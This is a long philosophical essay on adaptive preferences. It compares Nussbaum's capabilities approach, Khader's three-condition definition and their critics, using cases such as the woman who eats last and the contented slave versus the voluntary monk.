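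Nussbaum's best example comes from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women in the Indian state of Gujarat. Its members made videos of women like themselves working as health workers, and poor women who watched them gained the confidence to try new things. We regard this as an improvement in what the viewers want, but we would not if the videos had taught them to stay indoors or to expect beatings. Both kinds of video would change a woman's idea of herself, and Nussbaum doubts that we could tell them apart by a purely formal description of the process.

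The argument is stronger for some of her cases than for others. Facts about disease and nutrition probably explain much of the change in the village, since the women had not known that they were unwell. Jayamma, however, already knew how the kiln treated women. To object, she needed to believe that she deserved the same as the men, and information about wages alone would not have given her that belief.

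### What informed desire still contributes

Nussbaum gives informed desire a supporting role in justifying the list. Her main argument is about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and she tests it against our firmest moral judgements. She also wants people from many cultures, who know the alternatives and are not intimidated by others present, to agree that they would choose the list. She rejects the view that desires are irrelevant, which she calls "platonism", as too dismissive of experience.

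Nussbaum has changed her list of basic capabilities after discussing it with people from different countries. She had given little weight to property rights, partly because at an American law school she mostly heard about them from libertarians who opposed redistribution. Women in India told her how much it mattered to them to inherit equally and to own land in their own names, and she decided that she had been muddled. Participants disagreed about the capability to live in a relationship with animals and nature. Scandinavian participants insisted on adding it, but some South Asian participants thought it a romantic distraction when people were suffering. She keeps it on the list, though she says that the disagreement should lower our confidence in its place there.

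Desire also helps to show that a political system based on the list would last. Women who learn to read do not want to become illiterate again, and the villagers would not go back to their old conditions. Nussbaum compares this with Elster's farm worker, whose preference for the city is irreversible if it comes from learning. Some women do return to traditional lives. Nussbaum discusses Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but wanted other women to have the choice, and vehemently opposed a campaign to make veiling compulsory.

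Irreversibility is limited evidence, since Elster admitted that addictions can be irreversible too. Nussbaum also concedes that stories from women's self-help groups give the subject an optimistic slant. Women who disliked such a group and left would be less likely to tell her their stories. Another worry is that any regime could justify itself by pointing to desires it had created. Nussbaum answers that culture shapes personality but does not wholly create it, and cites the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who wrote that no argument can convince a hungry person that he is not hungry. The villagers are a difficult case for this answer, because they were malnourished and did not think they were. Nussbaum allows that culture can blunt such desires and claims only that it cannot remove them.

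Nussbaum's other reason for not giving desire the main role is that men's informed desires do not yet match the list. In Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti" (1913), a young husband loves his educated wife and sees that his family's cruelty is making her ill. He could take her away, but his father shouts at him, he does nothing, and she dies. Nussbaum argues that a procedure requiring him to respect her as an equal would not clearly have saved her, because he already regards them as equals in one sense, since both must obey the family. She expects men's informed desires to come to match the list over several generations, and thinks governments should rely on the list until then.

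### Examples without a definition

Khader complained that Nussbaum gives persuasive examples of adaptive preferences but no definition. Terlazzo agrees and reconstructs two definitions. On the broad one, a preference is adaptive if it fails to recognise the value of something on the list. On the narrow one, which fits Nussbaum's later work better, a person has an adaptive preference if she does not desire something on the list and her attitude formed while she lacked the capability for it. An educated citizen with every political right who sees no value in politics has an adaptive preference on the broad definition but not on the narrow one.

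The gap matters little when writing a constitution, because under either definition the citizen's indifference is no reason to abolish the vote. It matters much more to an aid worker who has to decide whose preferences to try to change. Under the broad definition, she might try to change the mind of anyone who disagreed with the list.

Khader also objects to how Nussbaum describes people with adaptive preferences. According to a review of Khader's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader attributes to Nussbaum the view that such people generally fail to want what is good for them, when in fact they want some of it and not the rest. The reviewer doubts that Nussbaum overlooked this. Jayamma's case supports the reviewer, since she accepted unequal pay but resisted any violation of her body. Nussbaum comes closest to the view Khader attributes to her when she remarks that some people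 have no autonomous self beneath their habits, but the remark is about Haimanti's husband and people's relations with at least some others, not about poor women's wishes for themselves.

### Whose idea of a good life?

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her list goes against what many women seem to want. She answers the charge of paternalism by comparing the list to religious liberty. A state can refuse to impose any religion, even one its officials believe to be true, and still require everybody to respect other people's freedom of conscience. In the same way, it can guarantee opportunities without consulting the preferences of people who would abolish them, and let citizens use those opportunities as they like.

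Terlazzo accepts that this avoids coercion, but her complaint about disrespect remains. If a state adopts the list as an account of what makes a life human, citizens who reflect carefully and reject an item may find it harder to think their own plans worth pursuing. Nussbaum had moved towards an answer in the late 1990s, when she began to present the list as a political agreement that people with different religions and philosophies could share. But Terlazzo points out that she went on describing the capabilities as what makes a life fully human, which is more than a political agreement needs. The objection therefore seems to count more against Nussbaum's description of the list than against providing anything on it, since a government can build a well without declaring what makes a life fully human.

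Nussbaum answers the charge that the idea of adaptive preferences is colonialist by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, who became India's first prime minister. Nehru wrote in a British prison that the British had treated India as a country house and kept the Indians in the servants' quarters, and that most Indians had come to accept this as natural. He saw recognising this adaptation as a step towards independence. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only the powerful use the idea. But Nehru was describing his own people, himself included, so the example does not show that a visiting American philosopher has the same standing to make that judgement.

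In *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), the philosopher Alison Jaggar examines how Nussbaum justifies the capabilities and whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* treats Jaggar's complaint that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power as one of the two main philosophical criticisms of the approach. The worry arises from Nussbaum's method, which begins with her own moral judgements and then looks for agreement among people who are suitably informed and unafraid. She says that the values governing these discussions are closely related to the capabilities on the list. If a woman rejects an item, a theorist can always suspect that she does so out of habit or fear, so the agreement is partly built into the method.

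*Women and Human Development* contains some material for a reply to Jaggar's critique. Any discussion worth consulting needs rules of this kind, since a meeting at which husbands silence their wives tells us little about what the wives want. The discussions also changed Nussbaum's mind about property, which she gave a more prominent place on her list after hearing from Indian women. But she kept the relationship with nature although some South Asian participants objected to it. She may have been right both times, but she made the final decision in both cases. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* draws three criteria for a global ethic from Jaggar's critique and argues that neither of Nussbaum's justifications meets them. It proposes to keep the capabilities but justify them through discourse ethics, the theory that moral norms get their authority from open discussion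 among the people they affect.

The dispute matters little in the villagers' case, because they asked for clean water themselves once they understood what they lacked. It matters more for items on the list that informed people still disagree about. For these, Khader proposes starting with a vaguer idea of flourishing and settling the details with the people concerned.

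## The woman who eats last and Khader's three-part definition

Khader's main example is a poor woman who undernourishes herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She may cook the meal, serve the men first and eat what is left, and if asked, she may say that this is what a good wife does. Unlike the villagers near Mahabubnagar, who had no clean water within reach, she has enough food in the house. Her hunger doesn't improve anyone's health, because the men would have enough without her share.

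Lemay's *Erreur de diagnostic* (2020) traces the example of the woman who eats last to a 1990 essay by Sen, in which the woman thinks she deserves less food than her husband. The economist Bina Agarwal challenged the example in 1997, arguing that women who defer to their families often know their own interests well enough but lack the power to pursue them.

Studies of how families share food support part of the example. In Bangladesh, women meet their calorie needs about as well as men do but fall further short on several critical nutrients. Pregnant and breastfeeding women get much less of most of these nutrients than they need. So a woman who eats last may fill up on rice while the men eat the fish.

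We cannot infer what she wants from such figures. *Women's Power in the Household* (Jayachandran and Voena 2025) reviews the models economists use for family decisions. In a unitary model, economists treat the family as a single chooser, so an unequal division of food looks like the family's preference. In a bargaining model, family members have their own preferences, and the outcome depends partly on each member's power, for example on what a wife could live on if the marriage ended. Her small share may then reflect her husband's preferences more than her own. Research in Bangladesh has linked the nutrients family members receive to the assets the wife brought to her marriage. Many women therefore probably eat badly because of how their families divide food, but we do not know how many of them prefer that division.

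### Why Khader does not appeal to autonomy

In her 2009 article, Khader objects to the view that such a woman's preference is nonautonomous. She argues that the view does not pick out the preferences that trouble us and gives public institutions poor guidance. She expands the argument in her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), where she argues that adaptive preferences are not autonomy deficits. She considers three procedural theories of autonomy and finds each implausible, unsuited to development work or morally objectionable.

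Like the contented sister, a wife who is grateful to her mother for teaching her to serve the men first would pass Frankfurt's and Christman's tests, but she would still be malnourished. The cinema-goer who wants ice cream fails Colburn's test, although no aid agency would worry about her. A theorist could make the conditions for autonomy stricter until the wife failed them, but then many ordinary preferences would fail too.

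An agency's diagnosis of the woman's problem suggests a remedy. If the problem is how well she reflects, the agency should help her reflect better, but her family would still expect her to eat least. Khader thinks that calling her nonautonomous puts the problem in her attitudes and neglects the deprivation behind them.

Strong substantive theories of autonomy match our intuitions better, since they would deny that this wife is autonomous. Khader objects to what they recommend. If the values behind the woman's preference are not her own, it seems to follow that she should abandon them. But her idea of a good wife may be bound up with her religion, her love for her children and her standing among the neighbours. An aid worker who told her to drop all this would be asking her to change far more than how she shares food. He might do better to point out that her children need a healthy mother,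 which she can accept without giving up any of her values.

Khader's 2009 article concludes that we need a theory of the good to identify which preferences deserve public scrutiny. The wife's preference is a problem because she is going hungry.

### The three conditions

Khader's definition covers only the defective preferences, which she calls "inappropriately adaptive". It has three conditions, which Cudd quotes in her review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing. The person must have formed it under conditions not conducive to basic flourishing. It must also be one "that we believe people might be persuaded to transform" after they examine it critically and experience better conditions.

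The wife's preference meets the first condition because she is undernourished. Eating last does not matter in itself, since a woman in a family with plenty of food could eat last every day and still be healthy.

The second condition is about the circumstances in which she formed the preference. She grew up poor, in a community that praises women for denying themselves. Khader does not require that she once wanted more food, as Elster would, or that the cause of her preference be hidden from her, as Colburn would. But the condition does exclude some harmful preferences from the definition. If a wrestler starves himself to qualify for a lower weight class, but grew up with enough to eat, a good school and other options, his preference is not inappropriately adaptive.

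It is less clear what this condition implies for rich countries. Lemay mentions a Western woman who has risky cosmetic surgery to meet patriarchal standards of beauty. If she is well fed, safe and educated, she meets the condition only if the standards themselves count as bad for flourishing. Khader's explicit subject is poor women in the global South, but Cudd thinks Khader's arguments should apply equally elsewhere. Lemay quotes Narayan's complaint that Western feminists exaggerate constraint in other cultures and choice in their own. To be consistent, anyone who counts norms about wives in a Bangladeshi village as bad conditions should also count norms about women's bodies in Montreal as bad conditions.

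The third condition concerns what the wife would do in better circumstances. Suppose she had some income of her own, knew women who ate with their husbands, and had talked over why the men get the larger share. If there is reason to think she might then want to eat properly, her preference is inappropriately adaptive. If she had really examined her preference and would still go without proper food, it is not. Weimer argues that only a concern for autonomy can justify exempting such a preference.

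The third condition is weaker than it seems. It requires only that she *might* change her mind, which is true of almost anybody. It also refers to what "we believe", so two observers with different evidence could classify the same preference differently. This is odd if the definition is meant to state a fact about the wife. It makes more sense as a rule for a development worker, who has to decide whether to raise the subject and can find out by raising it whether she would change her mind.

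In an article the following year in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is incompatible with a person's basic welfare and "causally related to the conditions of oppression under which it formed". A preference meets the second condition if, for example, it *would* disappear if the person lived in better conditions or learned the facts, including moral facts. This definition no longer depends on what observers believe. It is also narrower in one respect, because it excludes preferences formed under bad conditions that don't involve oppression, such as those a drought can create.

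The difference between "might" and "would" changes the verdict in some cases. Suppose the wife also took up smoking when she was young and poor. Smoking is bad for her, she formed the preference in deprivation, and she might be persuaded to stop, so the preference seems to meet all three conditions of the 2011 definition. But if she would go on smoking in comfort and with full knowledge of the risks, as many prosperous people do, the 2012 test gives no reason to connect her smoking with oppression, which seems the better verdict.

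### Bad conditions without helpless victims

The word "causally" in the later article is surprising, because Khader avoided saying in the book that bad conditions cause the preference. Cudd explains that Khader did not want to suggest that people with such preferences are mere victims of their conditions. In Khader's view, the wife is an agent who chooses reasonably among her options, and those options are more to blame than the culture.

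The two statements are easier to reconcile if we distinguish between depending on conditions and being determined by them. Suppose a commuter takes the bus but would take the train if there were one. Her habit depends on the lack of a train, but she still decided to take the bus. Similarly, the wife's preference may depend on her family's rules even though she thought about how to live with those rules and came to a decision. Khader's test requires only that a preference depend on conditions, not that conditions determine it.

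Her caution matters in practice. If an aid worker thinks custom alone produced the wife's preference, he has no reason to ask her about it, because her reasons would not be part of the explanation. If he thinks she reasoned her way to it, he needs to know what she was trying to achieve.

### Working out what flourishing requires

Khader's method for dealing with these preferences is deliberative perfectionism. It starts with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing, for instance that people need enough to eat, which relies on as few controversial assumptions as possible. An outsider uses this idea to notice that something may be wrong, then discusses it with the women concerned. Together they decide what flourishing requires in the women's circumstances, whether the women are falling short of it, and what would help.

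In the wife's village, the outsider might at first think that husbands and wives ought to eat together. The women might tell him that they enjoy eating without the men, but that there is never any fish left by the time they eat. The vague idea of flourishing is enough to establish that malnutrition is bad, while the discussion changes his view of what to do about it. Nussbaum also consulted women from several countries about her list, but she made the final decision about what stayed in it. Terlazzo reports that Khader considers the way Nussbaum developed the list elitist.

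Khader thinks discussion with the women also answers the usual objections to interfering with people's preferences. Charges that such projects are paternalistic, coercive or disrespectful lose much of their force if the women help to choose both the aim and the means. Khader replies to the objection that any account of flourishing imposes one culture's values on another by arguing that hers is too vague and minimal to belong to a single culture.

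Terlazzo calls Khader's account "otherwise excellent" but thinks its perfectionism undermines it, and she objects, as she does to Nussbaum's, that it is disrespectful. The wife can tell the outsider that he is wrong about the fish, but he came because he had already judged that she has a problem. This is a small worry when the problem is malnutrition, but it would be a bigger one if he had come about modesty or obedience, where a vague idea of flourishing gives little guidance and his own opinions would have more influence.

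The answers to all these objections depend on people wanting to flourish when they have the chance. Khader admits that some do not, and that these cases are difficult for her. Cudd suggests looking at how such preferences affect others. A wife who cannot be persuaded may still be teaching her daughters to eat last. That is a reason to act, but only because the daughters will go hungry, and it would hold even if nothing were wrong with the mother's preference.

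### Three mistakes outsiders make

Before anyone starts such a discussion, Khader wants them to make sure they have not misread what they see. She describes three typical mistakes, and even Cudd, who rejects the definition, finds her account of them very illuminating.

*Psychologising the structural* means treating a choice as a sign of what a person wants most when she is only making the best of a bad situation. The wife may eat little because her husband hits her if he thinks the portions are too small. Like Enoch's student who settles for second best, she may still prefer a full meal eaten in peace to any option she has.

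An outsider can also miss an *imposed trade-off* by treating flourishing as one quantity instead of several different goods. In Khader's example, a woman decides to risk HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband because she would lose her income and physical safety if she angered him. Someone concerned only with health might wrongly conclude that she does not care about infection or cannot stand up for herself.

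Cudd finds the example odd. She thinks the woman is simply choosing the lesser of two immediate evils, since she could die of AIDS later or of starvation or assault sooner. On this reading, physical security alone explains the choice, without any appeal to separate goods. Cudd is right that both mistakes involve a woman who had no good option, but the mistakes are different. Someone who mistakes structural constraints for psychological ones is wrong about which options a woman had, whereas someone who looks only at health can know all the options and still miss a trade-off.

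The remaining mistake is *confusing difference with deprivation*, or failing to see that an unfamiliar way of life may be good. The outsider who objected to separate meals made this mistake. A nutritionist would also make it if she saw a woman refuse food at noon and thought her deprived, not knowing that the woman was fasting for Ramadan and would eat a good meal after sunset.

### When a rational choice and a bad preference go together

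These warnings seem to exclude many cases. Yet Khader also holds that a rational choice can still come from an inappropriately adaptive preference, and that outsiders should then try to change only the conditions. Cudd asks why we should call the preference adaptive then, since nothing is wrong with the preference, only with the choice. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* raises a similar objection, using the case of a mother who cannot feed her daughter and realises that only a marriage to a financially secure man will keep the girl alive. According to the paper, most writers follow Khader's classification and treat a forced trade-off like this as a kind of adaptive preference. The paper argues that they should not, and that adaptive preferences are psychological traits.

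The objection seems right about the mother and the woman who risks HIV. Both would choose differently if they could, and what they most want is good for them. Khader's own warning about structural constraints gives her a reason to exclude such cases from her definition.

But Khader needs the category for a wife who believes that women deserve less food and whose husband would also beat her if she took more. The threat makes eating little rational whatever she believes, but the belief would keep her hungry even if he died. An outsider who persuaded her that she deserved more but left her with the same husband might get her hurt. So it makes sense to change the conditions first, as Khader recommends, and to discuss the belief once she can safely act on a different one.

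### Wanting some good things and not others

Khader attributes to Nussbaum the view that people like the wife generally fail to want what is good for them, and calls it the adaptive self view. She thinks instead that their self-denial is selective. The wife who gives up her food may insist on sending her daughter to school, hide some of the housekeeping money and refuse to let her mother-in-law insult her.

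On the adaptive self view, a development worker has to build up the wife's sense of her own worth from almost nothing, while on Khader's view he can look for places where she already resists and start there. If she thinks her daughter deserves to go to school as much as her son does, she may be open to the idea that her daughter deserves as much fish as her son, and then that she herself does too.

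Khader's claim also implies that the wife's eating too little is no reason to doubt her other stated wishes, such as wanting a job or wanting her sister-in-law to stay away.

### Does a bad remedy refute the diagnosis?

Cudd's most serious criticism is that Khader draws a metaphysical conclusion, that people with adaptive preferences do not lack autonomy, from practical and moral premises about how we should treat them. Cudd admits that this simplifies the argument, but thinks its basic structure is this: it would be wrong or useless to tell the wife to abandon her culture; if she lacked autonomy, we would have to tell her to abandon it; so she does not lack autonomy.

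Stated this way, the argument fails. If the usual treatment for an illness would harm a patient, she may still be ill and need a different treatment. Stoljar thinks that many of these preferences do involve an autonomy deficit, yet she opposes coercing the people who have them.

Part of Khader's case survives the criticism. Her claim that autonomy theories pick out the wrong preferences does not depend on what we should do about those preferences. Her practical premises are also relevant to which definition a development agency should use. An agency has good reason to avoid a definition that leads its staff to lecture hungry women about their values, even if some of those women do lack autonomy. So Khader's arguments support leaving autonomy out of the definition better than they support calling the women autonomous, and Stoljar accepts only the first conclusion.

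Cudd also argues that Khader's view makes poor women dependent on outsiders. She reasons that if autonomy is not the problem, the women do not need to improve their skills of self-government and cannot improve conditions in their own communities. This argument is less convincing, because a woman in full command of herself seems better placed to organise her neighbours than one who is not, and the women themselves could create the better conditions in Khader's third clause.

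### Did she prefer enough food all along?

Baber, who defended the wife who stays with a violent husband, thinks there is usually no inappropriately adaptive preference to explain. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber 2017) replies to Khader's book. Khader had argued that if development aimed to satisfy people's preferences, we would be obliged to satisfy preferences that bad circumstances have deformed. Baber answers that this confuses preferring something with desiring it.

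Baber takes the relevant kind of desire to be a craving, which causes frustration if it goes unsatisfied. She takes a preference to be a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information. A person can therefore prefer something she does not crave, or has never heard of. For example, Baber has trained herself not to long for bread and cheese while dieting, but she would eat cheese tomorrow if it stopped making her fat. She therefore still has an unsatisfied preference for cheese.

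Baber sets out preference rankings for Jayamma and Vasanti, and the wife's would be similar. She would most like to eat enough and have a contented husband. Her second choice would be eating too little with a contented husband, and her last would be eating enough with an angry one. Since she cannot have the first, she takes the second and doesn't waste energy longing for more. Satisfying her preferences would then mean making the first option available, which is just what Khader wants for her. A preference-based theory can recommend this without any account of flourishing.

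Baber accepts that preferences sometimes really change. In 1973, for example, bank robbers in Stockholm held several employees hostage in a vault. The hostages became attached to their captors, rejected the government's help and, once released, defended the robbers. One hostage, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by telephone to let her leave with them. The women in Nussbaum's stories, by contrast, took better options as soon as they believed those options were real, so Baber concludes that their preferences had not changed.

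Baber and Khader would classify the wife's preference in opposite ways on the same evidence. Suppose that she gets a safe chance to eat properly and takes it. For Baber, this shows that she preferred to eat properly all along. For Khader, it confirms the third condition, and so helps to show that her earlier preference *was* inappropriately adaptive. If she still goes without enough food, Baber would say that her preference has really changed, while Khader would have a reason not to count it as inappropriately adaptive.

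Much of the disagreement between Baber and Khader is about words, because they mean different things by "preference". Baber means what the wife would choose if she were fully informed. Khader means the preference she has now, which may include a sincere belief that the men should have more. They agree that the wife would be better off with enough to eat.

They disagree substantively when the wife's reason is a moral belief. Baber treats such beliefs as a kind of ignorance. She discusses surveys that asked whether a husband is justified in beating his wife in certain situations. In Nigeria, the share of women who said yes fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39 to 10 per cent over a similar period. Baber suggests that many women who said yes were reporting the local rules, and that they began to distinguish those rules from what is right as they learned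 about other places. This would explain why secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating, while paid work was not.

The figures fit her explanation, but they also fit the simpler explanation that many women used to think beating was justified and that younger or better educated women do not. Baber's theory also has trouble with a wife of the first kind. If she knows that women elsewhere eat as much as men and still thinks she deserves less, she does not lack information about how other people live. Baber would have to say that her preference has changed, like the hostages', and that going hungry does not make her worse off. Khader can at least say that hunger is bad for the wife, even if her persistence means she has no inappropriately adaptive preference to correct.

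Some women's behaviour seems to fit neither description. Khader discusses a paradox about microcredit, the small loans that development programmes make to poor women. Some borrowers gain an income but continue to act as subordinates, because this earns them respect in their communities. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* (2020) considers women who only pretend to be subordinate, to get both the money and the respect. It argues that neither Nussbaum nor Baber explains them satisfactorily. It also argues that living by deceit blurs the line between choosing rationally and rationalising, and that such women suffer a crisis of identity.

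Baber could reply that pretending is a sensible way to get two good things at once. That seems right about a woman who eats a good lunch in private and a small dinner in front of her husband. It is less clearly right about a woman who has pretended for twenty years and can no longer say at which meal she is pretending.

Khader draws a different lesson from microcredit, that income or additional choices empower women only if their lives go better as a result. A wife who starts to earn may face more violence at home. Cudd objects that Khader's view makes the woman's progress depend on how violent men react, and says the answer is to raise her income and reduce the violence. Khader could accept this, since the third condition refers to better conditions in general, and a wage alone does not provide those if her home is dangerous.

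### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

Cudd complains that Khader does not distinguish carefully enough between preferences and choices, and Baber makes a similar complaint about preferences and desires. In a 2017 article in *Hypatia*, Laura Engel proposed separating adaptive beliefs, choices, desires and values instead of using one term for them all.

The wife's case shows why this might help. She may eat too little because she *believes* that women need less food than men, in which case a health worker can correct her. She may *choose* to eat little because her husband will beat her otherwise, in which case she needs protection rather than advice. She may have lost her *desire* for more food after years of small meals, although she would be glad to be stronger. Or she may *value* self-denial as part of being a good wife. Khader's long discussion of what flourishing requires seems necessary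 only in this last case, because in the other three she already agrees with the outsider about what would be good for her.

We still need Khader's definition alongside Engel's categories to identify which beliefs, desires and values are a problem, and a woman's hunger remains a good reason to look into them. The categories can also overlap. A wife who fears her husband may adopt the belief that women need less food because it makes her small portions easier to bear, and she may then come to value her own restraint. An outsider cannot then address that value through discussion alone, because her fear is still producing it.

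## The contented slave and the voluntary ascetic

A slave who no longer wants his freedom may act and speak just like a monk who gave up the career and family he could have had. Each owns nothing, needs permission to leave the grounds, and spends his days on work that someone else has chosen. Each says that he is content and would not change places with anyone. Most people would still treat the slave's contentment as much weaker evidence of what is good for him, and a definition of defective adaptive preference ought to explain why.

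### From the Stoics to Berlin

The Stoics, ancient philosophers who held that virtue is enough for a good life, would have questioned the contrast between the slave and the ascetic. Epictetus, one of the most famous Stoics, was born a slave in the first century. He studied philosophy while still enslaved and taught it after he gained his freedom. His *Handbook* begins by separating what is up to us, such as our opinions and desires, from what is not, such as our property and reputation. Anyone who wants only what is up to him will always get it. Since Epictetus thought that to be free is to live as one wishes, he concluded that a slave could be free while a senator was not. He kept living simply when he no longer had to. After a thief took his iron lamp, he decided to replace it with a clay one, because people can only lose what they have.

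Epictetus trained himself to want little as a slave and still wanted little once he was free, so he is an example of both the contented slave and the voluntary ascetic. Slave owners had self-serving reasons for calling slaves contented. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his 1845 autobiography that slaves feared spies and so almost always said they were content when asked. One man complained about his owner's treatment of him to a stranger on the road, not knowing that the stranger was his owner, who soon sold him to a trader from Georgia. Douglass thought that an owner could make a slave really contented only by stopping him from thinking.

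Mill believed husbands had attempted something similar. In a passage Nussbaum quotes, he says that other masters relied on fear, but that a man wanted his wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". Men therefore used the whole of girls' education to teach that a good woman submits.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) objects to the Stoic idea itself, which he describes as a retreat into an inner citadel. A tyrant can threaten a man with prison or the loss of his property, but the threat has no force if the man stops caring about either. Berlin thinks that ascetics and Buddhist sages seek freedom in the same way. He accepts that this may give them serenity and strength, but denies that it makes them any freer. He compares giving up one's desires to ending the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg instead of healing the wound. He calls the doctrine a sublime form of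 sour grapes and argues that its logical conclusion is suicide, because people can be hurt for as long as they are alive.

This argument applies equally to the slave and the monk, since neither becomes freer by wanting less. But Berlin also says that a person's freedom depends on how many doors are open to him, whether or not he wants to go through them. By that measure, a monk who can leave is much freer than the slave. This does not settle whether the slave's *preference* is defective, because a Stoic slave may have thought harder about what he wants than the monk has.

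### Secluded women with mixed reasons

Many people with restricted lives are neither contented slaves nor voluntary ascetics. In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) criticises Western feminists for imagining veiled women as either "prisoners of patriarchy", who veil only because others force them to, or "dupes of patriarchy", who veil because they accept every norm of their culture. The dupe closely resembles the contented slave. Narayan argues that the secluded Sufi Pirzadi women are neither prisoners nor dupes.

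The women complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly, and they joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them from knowing much about the world. Yet for many, the burqa is part of who they are. Others like it because they can go out in a hurry without changing their old clothes. Some tell their husbands they are going to the bazaar and then go to the cinema, knowing that their husbands would not recognise them in the street.

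Such a woman has accepted a set of conditions that she cannot separate, so any test of "her preference for veiling" would treat several attitudes as one. She may value modesty for its own sake, as a monk values silence, and put up with her ignorance of the world only because it comes with the rest. Her decision to veil is good evidence that she cares about modesty or her family's approval, but no evidence that she would turn down an education.

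### Procedural tests of the pair

Elster's test is whether a preference has a hidden cause. As Nussbaum notes, he distinguishes adaptation from precommitment, in which a person deliberately reduces his own options. A young man who wants a life of prayer and takes vows to protect it has precommitted himself. His preference came before the restriction, so it was not initially adaptive. The slave's options were narrow from the start, and if he came to despise freedom as the fox in the fable came to despise the grapes, his preference fails the test.

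But other slaves would pass. One might correctly explain that he stopped wanting freedom because he could not bear to keep longing for it. A Stoic slave would also pass, since he changed himself on purpose. Some monks would fail, such as one who entered the monastery after a woman rejected him and has convinced himself that he always found the world empty. The test separates people who know why they are content from people who don't, and both groups include slaves and monks.

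Tests of reflective endorsement have a similar difficulty. The slave may reflect carefully on his life and on how he came to accept it, and approve of both. As Walsh explains, this is an old puzzle for procedural theories of autonomy, which have to say whether someone can autonomously choose to stop choosing. Marina Oshana, whom Walsh discusses, holds that a person who gives up making his own choices is not fully autonomous, even if he could still make them. On her view the willing slave is not fully autonomous, and the same seems true of a monk who has vowed to obey his abbot.

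Walsh's own view, that a person can authorise a life of deference at the start or later, distinguishes the two cases better. The monk normally authorised his when he joined. The slave can do so only after he is enslaved, when withholding approval would not free him. This gives us some reason to trust the monk's endorsement more, because he had a choice rather than because he reflected better.

Enoch's test of history works much better for the ordinary slave. If he stopped wanting freedom because he could not bear to lack it, the grave injustice of slavery shaped his preference in the way Enoch has in mind. Monks and nuns usually pass the test, but not always. Arcangela Tarabotti, a seventeenth-century Venetian nun, attacked fathers who put their daughters into convents to save the cost of a dowry. If a girl put there for that reason came to love the convent, her preference would have a deficit,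 at least until she made it her own.

Epictetus is a harder case for Enoch. If slavery drew him to Stoicism, injustice helped to produce his taste for a simple life. He kept that taste as a free man, when he could have lived differently, so Enoch could say that he eventually made it his own. But the day before he was freed, the taste was presumably not yet fully his, even though he had the same reasons for it as the day after. Enoch can make this less odd by pointing out that autonomy comes in degrees, and that endorsing a simple life is more convincing after someone has tried being free.

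### Fasting and starving

Nussbaum's test starts from what each person could do instead. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she uses an example from Sen to explain the difference between a capability and a functioning, which is something a person actually does or is. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same nutritional functioning, but they have different capabilities because only the person who is fasting is able to eat. So Nussbaum wants governments to make sure that everyone can get food, and she rejects the philosopher Richard Arneson's view that governments may also use their power to make people live healthily.

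The monk could own property, travel or look for a job, but the slave cannot. So the slave is below the threshold for several capabilities, and his contentment is no reason to keep him there. An observer can judge this without knowing how either man came to be content or how well he has reflected, which is an advantage over the procedural tests. She also does not have to think the monk is living well.

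The test also shows how a state can free the slave without overriding him. Narayan opposes laws that force women to unveil, comparing them to police chasing women who wear make-up and making them scrub their faces. Such a law coerces the woman herself, whereas a law against slavery coerces the owner, and a freed man who likes the estate can ask for wages and stay. The state can therefore pass the law without first deciding whether his contentment was genuine.

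Releasing the slave may not be enough. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, such as literacy and self-confidence, from combined capabilities, which are internal capabilities together with the social and economic conditions for using them. Epictetus describes a slave who longs for freedom, gets it, and then has nowhere to eat. The man remembers that his master used to clothe him, feed him and look after him when he was ill. If he went back, he would in some sense be choosing to, but he would be like the person who starves, not the one who fasts.

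### Vows that cannot be undone

A monk is like someone who fasts only as long as he can stop. In medieval England, the crown ordered its officers to arrest monks who had left their houses without permission. Suppose a man freely took his vows under such a law at twenty and is still happy at forty. At twenty he was like someone who fasts. At forty he lives as he always did and wants the same things, but like the contented slave, he cannot leave or own property. On Nussbaum's test, he has fallen below the threshold through his own free choice, and it is unclear whether we should look at the options he had at twenty or those he has at forty.

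People can also lose a capability without a law taking it away. Nussbaum notes that an internal capability may fade if a person has no opportunity to use it. A hermit who hasn't spoken to anyone for decades may no longer be able to live in a town.

Nussbaum says that virtually everyone who uses her approach would prohibit slavery, even when someone has agreed to it by contract. She contrasts this with theories that rely only on preferences. The legal scholar Richard Posner, who used such a theory for years, came to think that it seemed to require the courts to enforce contracts of self-enslavement. Nussbaum is less definite about other choices that destroy capabilities, such as selling an organ or taking hard drugs. She thinks people can reasonably disagree about them, and leaves most of them to politics.

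A permanent vow, like a contract of slavery, gives other people lasting authority over a person's life. But it is also an exercise of religious liberty, which is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, and for some believers the vow would be worth less if they could take it back. One solution is for the state to allow such vows but not enforce them. The monk then keeps the capability to leave, so his staying is evidence of what he wants now, not just of what he wanted when he took the vow.

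This means he can't have a binding vow, even if he wants one because he distrusts his future self. That loss seems acceptable, since enforcing the vow would mean holding him to a life he had come to hate on the grounds that he once loved it. Even without enforcement, a monk of sixty who has given away all his property may have no real opportunity to leave unless someone would house him.

### Weimer's argument against Khader

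Khader's definition usually gives the expected verdicts. Most slaves' lives are inconsistent with basic flourishing, slavery is a bad condition in which to form any preference, and the slave might well want freedom once he had experienced it. The case of a slave with a mild owner is less clear, because he may be healthy, well fed and safe from violence. His situation is not obviously inconsistent with a vague idea of flourishing that begins with food and health, but it is inconsistent with Nussbaum's list, which includes property and freedom of movement. Khader could answer that his safety is not worth much if it depends on his owner's temper and on who inherits him.

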